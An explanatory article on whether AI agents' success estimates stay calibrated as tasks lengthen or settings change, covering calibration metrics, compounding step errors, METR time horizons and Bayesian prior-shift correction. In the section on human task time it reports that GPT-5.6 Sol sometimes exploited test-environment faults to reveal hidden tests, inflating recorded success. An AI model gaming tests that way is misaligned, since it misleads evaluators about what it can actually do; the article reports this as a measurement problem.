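# Whether AI agents' confidence stays calibrated on longer tasks and in unfamiliar environments

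## What a calibrated success estimate is and what can change after it is checked

A success estimate is a probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI agent will complete its current task, produced by the agent or by a program watching it. Suppose a coding agent has produced estimates on several hundred tasks that would each take a skilled programmer about half an hour, and about 80% of the runs with an estimate of 0.8 succeeded. The agent's owner now gives it a job that would take the same programmer two days, in a codebase where the agent has never worked. A few steps in, the estimate is again 0.8, and the owner has to decide whether to let the agent work overnight unsupervised. The results on half-hour tasks justify this only if runs with an estimate of 0.8 still succeed about 80% of the time on longer jobs in unfamiliar code.

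Here, an agent is a language model that acts repeatedly instead of answering once. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model receives the history so far and chooses an action, the environment carries it out, and the resulting observation is added to the history. The agent acts through tools, which are programs such as a file editor, a command line or a web search. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop, stores the memory and passes tool output back. A run, or trajectory, is one attempt at one task from the first step to the end. In what follows, a run either succeeds (1) or fails (0).

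Task length can mean the number of steps an agent takes or the time a skilled human would need. The two often rise together, but the number of steps also depends on the agent's tools. For example, an agent whose editor can rename a function throughout a codebase needs one step for a change that could take another agent fifty. An advantage of using human time is that people can estimate it before any agent has tried the task.

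### Where the estimates come from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Every run produces these token probabilities, and the simplest success estimates average them. Zhang and colleagues compare an average over the last step with an average over all steps. A high average means that the text was predictable to the model, which suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the work went well. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use token probabilities more directly. They show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the estimate.

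Verbalized confidence is a number the model states when asked. In Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the prompt requires the agent to write one action at each step and, on the next line, a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the entire attempt will succeed. Specifying the entire attempt matters because an agent can take many sensible steps and still fail. Much earlier work instead measured confidence that the current answer or step was correct.

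A probe is a small, separate classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. Researchers fit the probe on runs whose outcomes they already know. In a typical recipe, from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), researchers replay a recorded run, cut it after the agent's first, third, fifth or tenth turn, and take the 2,048 activations at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression that turns those activations into a probability of success. Probes can also work on activations from before the model has written anything, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026).

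Developers often use a fitted function, called a calibrator, to combine several raw signals from a run into one success estimate. Calibrators and probes depend on the runs used to fit them. Verbalized confidence needs no fitting, but anyone relying on it still has to check it on some set of runs.

### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates are calibrated when they agree with how often runs succeed. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should turn out correct. In symbols, for every value p,

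P(success | estimate = p) = p.

The probability on the left refers to a particular population of runs, so a claim that an agent is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, tools, and environment. A single run cannot refute an estimate of 0.8, because one in five runs given that estimate should fail.

Discrimination is a separate property from calibration. Estimates discriminate well when successful runs tend to get higher numbers than failed ones, however high or low the numbers are overall. The table uses ten invented runs to show that estimates can have one property without the other. It compares the agent's raw estimates with two alternatives. One gives every run the base rate, which is the share of runs that succeed (here 4 in 10), and the other subtracts 0.3 from every raw estimate.

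| Run | Raw estimate | Base rate every time | Raw estimate minus 0.3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The raw estimates average 0.7 and the success rate is 0.4, so the overconfidence gap, the first number minus the second, is 0.3. A gap of zero would not prove calibration, because estimates that are too high on some runs and too low on others cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that kind of cancelling. It sorts runs into bins of similar estimates, takes the absolute distance between mean estimate and success rate in each bin, and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the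 runs:

ECE = Σ (runs in bin ÷ all runs) × |mean estimate in bin − success rate in bin|.

Three of the five runs with an estimate of 0.9 succeeded, a rate of 0.6. One of the five with an estimate of 0.5 succeeded, a rate of 0.2. The gap between estimate and success rate is 0.3 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.3.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better. The three successes at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the two failures at 0.9 contribute 0.81 each, and the five runs at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.9, which divided by ten runs gives a score of 0.29.

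AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance level. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 12 pairs, the failure has the higher estimate in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71.

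| Estimates | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Base rate every time | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Raw minus 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Repeating the base rate for every run gives an ECE of exactly zero here, and would give one near zero on fresh runs from the same population, but it doesn't help in deciding which runs to trust. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, call such predictions "perfectly calibrated but uninformative". Subtracting 0.3 from every estimate also removes the whole calibration error, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the runs doesn't change. Any rescaling that preserves the order can correct the level of the estimates but cannot improve the ranking.

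The Brier score depends on both properties. Ovadia and colleagues write it as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the ten runs, uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, whatever the estimates are. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates are from the base rate, and is 0.04 for the raw estimates. Reliability is the squared calibration error, which is 0.09 for the raw estimates and zero for the other two sets. The raw estimates therefore score 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.29, which is worse than the 0.24 from always estimating the base rate, even though they contain information about which runs will succeed.

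Results from real agents show the same pattern. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Zhang and colleagues took the average token probability of an agent's last step and applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every estimate by one fitted number. The ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139, but the AUROC barely changed, going from 0.614 to 0.610. Even after scaling, the Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

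Published ECE values depend on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the scale into bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses a hundred. Small samples also add error. If runs given a confidence of 0.8 really succeed 80% of the time, only 41% of five-run batches will contain exactly four successes, and the rest will show a calibration error even though the estimates are calibrated.

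AUROC has a different weakness when agents report confidence at every step. Hathidara points out that confidence can be appropriately high at a step because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over, and that an AUROC pooled over all steps mixes these reasons together. In Hathidara's three test environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.787 to 0.855. Hathidara therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and at the same step.

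Whether the ranking or the level of the estimates matters more depends on how they are used. Someone who has ten finished runs and time to check three needs only a good ranking. The owner in the opening example has a single run and a threshold, so the level must be right. It must also be right for software that ends a run early once the outcome seems settled. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that stops a run when its confidence in success or in failure crosses 0.95. Stopping then is safe only if about 95% of those predictions come true.

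### What can change between the check and the use

The source is the setting in which someone fitted or checked the estimates, and the target is the setting in which someone later relies on them. A dataset shift is any difference between the two in the joint distribution of signals and outcomes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts these shifts by what changes and what stays fixed, and its categories apply fairly well to agents.

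The mix of tasks can change. Suppose the half-hour tasks were split evenly between bug fixes, of which the agent completed 95%, and redesigns of existing code, of which it completed 65%. An estimate of 0.8 for every task was perfectly calibrated. If the next project consists only of redesigns, the same estimate is 15 points too high, even though the agent has not become worse at them. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the chance of success for any given input stays the same. Estimates stay calibrated under this shift if they were right for each kind of task separately, not just on average.

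That protection is limited because, as González and colleagues note, a classifier may be wrong about kinds of input that were rare in its training data. They cite theoretical work that requires, roughly, that every kind of case in the target also appear in the source. A two-day job doesn't meet that requirement if the source contained only half-hour jobs. Its success estimate is then an extrapolation, and the source data cannot show whether that extrapolation is sound.

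The base rate can change while the signals within each outcome stay the same. Suppose the ten runs with corrected estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 are scaled up to 400 bug reports, of which the agent fixes 160. The owner then installs a repair script that runs first and fixes 100 of those 160, easy and hard ones alike, and none of the others. The agent now gets 300 reports and fixes 60. Its successful runs look the same as before, as do its failed runs, but a smaller share of runs succeed. By the proportions in the table, 45 successes and 80 failures now carry an estimate of 0.6, so only 36% of the runs at that level succeed. The AUROC is unchanged. This is called prior shift, and González and colleagues observe that in general no classifier can be calibrated on two samples that differ in this way. Bayes' theorem gives a correction once the new base rate is known. The example is artificial because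 real cases rarely fit it cleanly. González and colleagues also write that it is hard to meet or verify the condition of unchanged signals within each outcome in practice.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between signal and outcome, is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent's confidence rises whenever a project's automated tests pass. In the source projects the tests were thorough, so passing them nearly always meant that the work was done. In the new codebase the tests cover a tenth of the program. The agent's confidence still rises when they pass, but it is now a much weaker sign of success. A search tool that begins to return outdated documentation would have a similar effect. The estimates may also stop ranking likely successes above likely failures, and rescaling can't fix that. *Shift Happens* (2021), which deals with classifiers in general, explains that adapting to concept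 shift is difficult because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

Cao's audit tested a predictor that estimated outcomes from the logs of partly finished runs. The agents all attempted the same 500 software tasks, and the predictor was tested on agents whose runs were not used to train it. Even after a correction using the new agent's true base rate, the predictor's success estimates for GPT-5 mini differed from the actual rate by a median of 0.138, and its failure estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 by a median of 0.111. Because the tasks were the same and the correction accounted for the base rate, the most likely explanation is that the relation between log and outcome changed. However, Cao found no such differences across agents in general and could not reproduce these two errors on a second benchmark.

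Harder tasks, a new base rate and misleading signals can each lower the success rate, so a drop alone does not show which of these changes has occurred. The two-day job in the unfamiliar codebase could easily involve all three.

### What earlier work found

The concern that calibration can worsen on new data predates AI agents. When Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that temperature scaling could calibrate modern neural networks, they assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks, then tested them on altered data, including images with 16 types of distortion at 5 levels of intensity. As the shift grew, accuracy fell and calibration worsened, whichever method produced the estimates. Temperature scaling did well on unaltered images but lost much of its benefit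 as distortions got stronger. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Averaging several independently trained networks was the most robust method.

How much calibration worsens varies by model. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers in 2021 and found that calibration decayed more slowly in some recent designs, enough that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. This is a reason not to apply numbers from old classifiers to current agents, even if the effect goes in the same direction.

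Later work on language models has mostly studied single questions and answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether it would get a trivia question right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, they still ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but their Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a version also trained on arithmetic. The two versions ranked questions almost equally well, so most of that difference must come from how high or low the estimates were. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than answering 0.5 every time, because the model gave low estimates to nearly everything.

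After training on trivia alone, the model was mostly underconfident on new kinds of questions. After training on four kinds of tasks, it was better calibrated on a fifth, school mathematics problems, but overconfident. A shift to new kinds of questions therefore does not always inflate confidence, and we would need a separate reason to expect agents to become overconfident on longer tasks.

More recent methods reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. It reports lower calibration error than the strongest single-confidence baseline on GPQA and on trivia, but notes that calibration outside the training distribution remains challenging. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a model tuned on human preferences was clearly overconfident under distribution shift. Temperature scaling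 only partly corrected this, and the paper's proposed training method came much closer to correcting it fully. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method with one version that relies on the link between token probabilities and agreement among a model's repeated answers. That version was well calibrated on data like its calibration set but did worse than raw token probabilities in the mathematics transfer tests, apparently because the link differs between datasets.

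## Why longer tasks can make the same estimates too high

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, so to stay calibrated, its estimate of success must drop as tasks get longer. There are several reasons to expect the estimate to drop too slowly or not at all. Each depends on assumptions about how agents fail and what changes their estimates.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a run has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The whole run then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose also that the agent gets 98% of its steps right, but the program that estimates its chance of success assumes 99%.

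| Steps | True success rate | Estimate | Gap in points | Estimate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 8.7 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 | 1.66 |
| 69 | 24.8% | 50.0% | 25.2 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 23.3 | 2.76 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13.4% | 11.6 | 7.62 |

The gap between the estimated and true success rates is largest at about 69 steps, then shrinks as both rates approach zero. Because the assumed error rate is half the true one, the true success rate is roughly the square of the estimate. If the estimate is x, the gap is about x − x², which peaks at 0.25, or 25 percentage points, when x is 0.5. A more accurate agent reaches the same peak after more steps. If its true step accuracy is 99.8% and its assumed accuracy is 99.9%, the gap peaks at about 693 steps.

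Whether overconfidence grows with length therefore depends on how it is measured. All runs of a given length get the same estimate here, so the ECE equals the gap. By that measure, calibration gets worse up to 69 steps and then improves, but the ratio in the last column keeps growing. At 200 steps, the estimate is 13% and the true success rate is about 2%. An owner deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised would refuse at either rate, so the error does little harm. But an owner who plans to rerun the agent until it succeeds would expect to need seven or eight attempts, when the true average is 57.

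Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same two assumptions, a constant independent step accuracy and no recovery from errors, to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, this gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%. They argue that small gains in step accuracy can bring large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Small errors in estimating step accuracy are magnified in the same way and are hard to catch on short tasks. In the example, the calibration error for a single step is only 0.01, which most people would consider excellent. The owner would have to check nearly 800 steps to bring twice the standard error of the measured accuracy down to one percentage point.

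### Confidence that stays flat

The compounding example assumes that the estimate accounts for length and is wrong only about the accuracy of each step. Some estimates don't change with length at all. A likely example is the average token probability, which is the same over a hundred equally predictable steps as over ten. Another is a calibrator fitted only on runs of similar length.

If an estimate has the value c at every length and s(n) is the success rate at length n, the overconfidence gap is c − s(n). Between a shorter length n₁ and a longer length n₂ it grows by

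s(n₁) − s(n₂),

which is exactly the fall in success. For example, with a constant estimate of 0.8 and success rates of 80%, 50% and 20% on short, medium and long tasks, the gaps are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Unlike the gap from compounding, this one has no peak. It approaches 0.8 as success approaches zero. If confidence falls a little with length, the gap grows by the fall in success minus the fall in confidence.

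An agent with flat confidence can be underconfident on short tasks. If it completes 95% of them, the same estimate of 0.8 is 15 points too low, and calibration at first improves as tasks get longer and the success rate falls toward 80%. Its estimates may also distinguish likely successes from likely failures among tasks of one length, since they can vary between runs while their average stays the same. This algebra can't determine how much agents' confidence changes during long runs, which is an empirical question.

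### Human judgments of compound and difficult tasks

People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, who studied such judgments in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973). Participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had about a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷), compared with 50% for the single draw.

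Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring. People start from the 90% chance of a single draw and don't adjust far enough for the other six. They apply the same explanation to planning, where people become too optimistic about projects that need a series of things to succeed, such as developing a new product. An agent would make the same mistake if it based its estimate for a whole run on how likely its next step was to work. The analogy is plausible because language models learn from human writing, but experiments with marbles aren't evidence that agents form their estimates this way.

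Psychologists have also found that people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported this pattern, known as the hard-easy effect, in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977). If longer tasks are harder for agents, a similar effect would make them overconfident on long tasks and possibly underconfident on short ones.

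However, part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) that earlier work had paid too little attention to how overconfidence is calculated. Researchers measure it by subtracting people's success rate from their confidence. If they also use the success rate to decide which questions are hard, a question that people happen to get wrong by chance will look harder, and people will look more overconfident about it.

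Suppose an agent tries each of 100 tasks five times, with a 70% chance of success on every attempt, and always estimates 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated. By luck alone, it will succeed all five times on about 17 tasks, which will look easy and have a gap of −0.3. It will succeed at most twice on about 16 others, which will look hard and have a gap of at least 0.3.

Confidence estimates also cannot go below 0%. On tasks that an agent almost never completes, they can therefore be much too high but only slightly too low, so even random errors look like overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared once they controlled for the ends of the confidence scale and for the built-in dependence on the success rate.

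Comparing tasks by length can avoid the first of these artefacts if the lengths come from human working times, because an agent's bad luck then cannot move a task into the long group. It does not avoid the second. Neither objection affects the flat-confidence calculation, because a constant estimate of 0.8 is too high when only 20% of runs succeed. But the critique does cast doubt on whether such a gap shows a special bias about hard tasks.

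### Errors that agents repair or repeat

The formula pⁿ treats every error as fatal, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that can recover by noticing a failed test, undoing an edit or searching again. Suppose the agent in the table makes an error on 2% of its steps but repairs half of these errors before they affect the result. Only about 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the agent completes 37% of 100-step runs instead of 13%, and the estimate that seemed overconfident is correct.

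Other features of agents can make these estimates too high. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that any failures would come from carrying out the steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

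All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was 99% accurate at every step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The accuracy of individual turns also declined as the runs went on. The researchers judged each update separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't count against later ones.

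To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model saw. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text is one cause. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when they inserted errors, and it fell more as they inserted more. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length up to 100 turns, but they remained susceptible to their own errors.

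The decline with length lowers the chance of completing a run without any mistake, so accuracy measured on the first few steps gives too high an estimate. Self-conditioning can't lower that chance, because it begins only after a first mistake, but it can lower the success rate when mistakes are repairable. If an earlier error makes the agent in our example half as likely to repair a mistake, 1.5% of steps do lasting damage, and success over 100 steps falls from 37% to 22%.

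Self-conditioning varies with the model and how it is run. In the same experiments, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the likely continuation, and the record did not include their reasoning from previous turns. For models that did not reason first, removing old turns from the record also helped, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

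Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, each with a success rate of at least 80%. Assuming constant accuracy, these lengths correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference too small for a short test to detect. The models date from 2025, and adding numbers leaves out most of what can go wrong in real work. However, the researchers also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks.

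*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider a correct answer can lead it to give a wrong one, and recommends counting these new errors as well as the corrected ones. Success over many steps depends on the balance between the two, which can't be determined from step accuracy alone.

### Success against human task time

The research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) records whether whole runs succeed, so its results already include any recovery from mistakes along the way. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and that METR took the geometric mean of the successful times.

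Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the human time at which the agent succeeds on half its runs, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h ÷ t)^β. The fit is fairly good, although Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between their tasks of under a minute and their longer ones.

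METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. Odds of success of 4 to 1 at 4 hours and 1 to 1 at 16 hours imply a β of 1, so doubling the human time halves the odds. The success rate then falls from 94% on 1-hour tasks to 67% at 8 hours, 50% at 16 and 33% at 32. An estimate of 94% that was right for 1-hour tasks would be 44 points too high on 16-hour tasks. If the 80% horizon were 3 hours, the curve would be slightly flatter, and the success rate at 32 hours would be 36%.

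The long end of the curve is uncertain. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Cheating can also make recorded success rates too high. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example to reveal hidden tests. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated these attempts, and METR considered none of the values reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. If that share applied to tasks with a recorded success rate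 of 50%, the real rate would be at most 42%, and an estimate of 50% would be too high.

Even so, the curve gives a rough idea of the owner's risk in the opening example. If the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and its success rate falls with the same slope as Mythos Preview's, it has an 11% chance of completing the two-day job, which is sixteen working hours. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, which imply a steeper slope that would lower the chance to 3%. In either case, an estimate that stayed at 0.8 would be far too high.

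The estimate depends on the shape of the curve as well as its slope. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined the simpler idea that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of success would then have a half-life, declining exponentially with task length as pⁿ does. Under that assumption, the owner's agent would have less than a 0.1% chance of completing the two-day job. As *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out, METR's curve does not assume exponential decay, but it needs an extra parameter for each model. We cannot determine which of the two curves to extend from results on half-hour tasks alone.

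METR's curve often falls more slowly than an exponential one, and Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has got through the first hours of a job should become more confident about the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support Ord's conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls from 73% on one-hour tasks to 58% on two-hour tasks, a loss of a fifth. Between four and eight hours, it falls by only about 6% per hour. The risk appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant-risk tasks can always produce METR's curve when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview on the figures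 above.

If an agent's failures come mainly from bad luck, a second attempt at the same task will often have a different result from the first, but if some tasks are beyond the agent, both attempts at those tasks will usually fail. Zhao used the agreement between attempts to estimate whether the risk rises or falls with task length after accounting for differences between tasks. None of the main analyses showed a falling risk for any model. In METR's older data, all five of the most capable models showed signs of a rising risk. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising risk, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The results also rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and a rising risk could simply mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time.

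These repeated attempts also show that a task's length is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it. Zhao notes that Nguyen and Fithian looked at cases where an agent had tried a task several times and found that all the attempts had the same result in 83% of them. If the outcomes had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A 50% success rate on sixteen-hour tasks therefore probably combines many tasks that the agent nearly always completes with many that it nearly always fails. An estimate of 0.5 for each task would match the base rate, but the owner could not use it to tell which kind of task the agent was facing.

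The curve also does not transfer directly from test tasks to ordinary work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to estimate the 80% horizon for real research tasks, which came to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of this gap comes from how people measure time, because an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed, but that is not enough to explain all of it. On the curve above, Mythos Preview would complete about 98% of 16-minute test tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed about 80% of real tasks of that length. An estimate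 of 98% based on the tests would therefore be about 18 points too high for the real tasks, even though they take the same amount of time.

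## How a change in the success rate breaks calibration and how it is corrected

If an agent completes 98% of its test tasks but only 80% of real ones, its confidence estimates have to come down by different amounts, not by 18 points each. Bayes' theorem gives the right amount for each estimate, provided that the change is a pure prior shift, meaning that the success rate changes but the distribution of signals within successful runs and within failed runs stays the same.

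### Correcting the odds

The derivation is simplest in odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If x stands for the signals from a run and π for the base rate, then by Bayes' theorem

P(success | x) ÷ P(failure | x) = [P(x | success) ÷ P(x | failure)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right is how much more common these signals are in successful runs than in failed ones. Prior shift leaves it unchanged. The second factor is the odds of success before anyone looks at the signals, and it is the only part that differs between source and target. Dividing the target's equation by the source's gives

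corrected odds = original odds × r,

where r is the target's base-rate odds divided by the source's. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave the version for any number of classes: multiply each class's probability by its new base rate over its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the base rate was 70% in the source and is 20% in the target. The odds are 2.33 and 0.25, so r is 0.25/2.33, or 0.107. An estimate of 0.90 has odds of 9. Multiplying by r gives odds of 0.96, which is a probability of 0.49. An estimate of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which become odds of 0.16, a probability of 0.14.

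The same method can correct for longer tasks. If an agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 50% of sixteen-hour tasks, as Claude Mythos Preview does on METR's curve, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so r is 0.25. A confidence estimate of 0.90 then becomes 0.69.

| Original estimate | Base rate falls from 70% to 20% | Base rate falls from 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
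| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The correction adds the same number, ln r, to every estimate on the log-odds scale. Temperature scaling always leaves an estimate of 0.5 unchanged, but a fall in the base rate from 80% to 50% should lower that estimate to 0.2.

An estimate of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so no value of r can lower it. Agents that state their confidence as a whole percentage can answer 100, and someone then has to replace that estimate with one slightly below 1. The corrected estimate depends on the replacement. With r at 0.107, 0.99 becomes 0.91, but 0.999 becomes 0.99. The correction also fails if every run in the target succeeds, because r is then infinite. Cao had to exclude one agent for this reason.

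### What moves an agent's base rate

Developers commonly balance a probe's training data by randomly discarding some of the more frequent outcome, and this meets the condition exactly. Suppose a developer has 2,000 successful runs and 500 failures, and fits a probe on all the failures and 500 randomly chosen successes. The base rate is 50% in the probe's training data but 80% across the agent's runs. Because the successes were chosen at random, their signals are typical of all successes, so the correction with r = 4 is right and changes an estimate of 0.60 to 0.86. Saerens and colleagues had a similar design in mind, a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

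Most other causes of a new base rate, most obviously task difficulty, also change the signals. In Cao's second benchmark, agents completed 5,178 of 15,889 runs (33%), while the agent with the infinite r had completed every test run on the first. For the sixteen-hour tasks above, the corrected estimate of 0.69 is right only if failed runs look like failed four-hour runs, and they may not. An agent that has misread the requirements can work smoothly for many hours, so its failure looks like a success for longer. A successful long run may also contain many failed tests and repairs, which were signs of trouble on short tasks.

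A model upgrade can raise the base rate a lot. On METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete about 47% of one-hour tasks and Mythos Preview about 94%. That makes r about 18, which turns an estimate of 0.30 into 0.89. An owner who kept the old calibrator would badly underestimate the new model. But a new model also works differently, so the old signals may no longer predict success in the same way.

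Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, found such a change after models were trained to use tools with reinforcement learning. They took methods that estimate whether a model's answer is correct, fitted them on runs from before this training, and applied them to runs from after it. On one set of factual questions, the AUROC of a method that reads the model's internal activations fell from 0.745 to 0.491, slightly worse than chance. Prior shift alone would not have changed the AUROC.

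They then looked only at questions for which both versions of the model had the same tool results and gave the same final answer, so the base rate was the same for both. For three methods, the AUROC was still 0.087 to 0.133 lower on the newer version's runs, which no odds correction can fix. The effect depends on the signals, however. Of the six methods they tested, one kept almost the same AUROC after the training and one improved.

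Changing the scaffold can have an effect of similar size. In the last section's example, letting an agent repair half of its errors raised its success rate over 100 steps from 13% to 37%, which makes r almost 4. An error also became weaker evidence of failure, because every run with an error used to fail and many now succeed.

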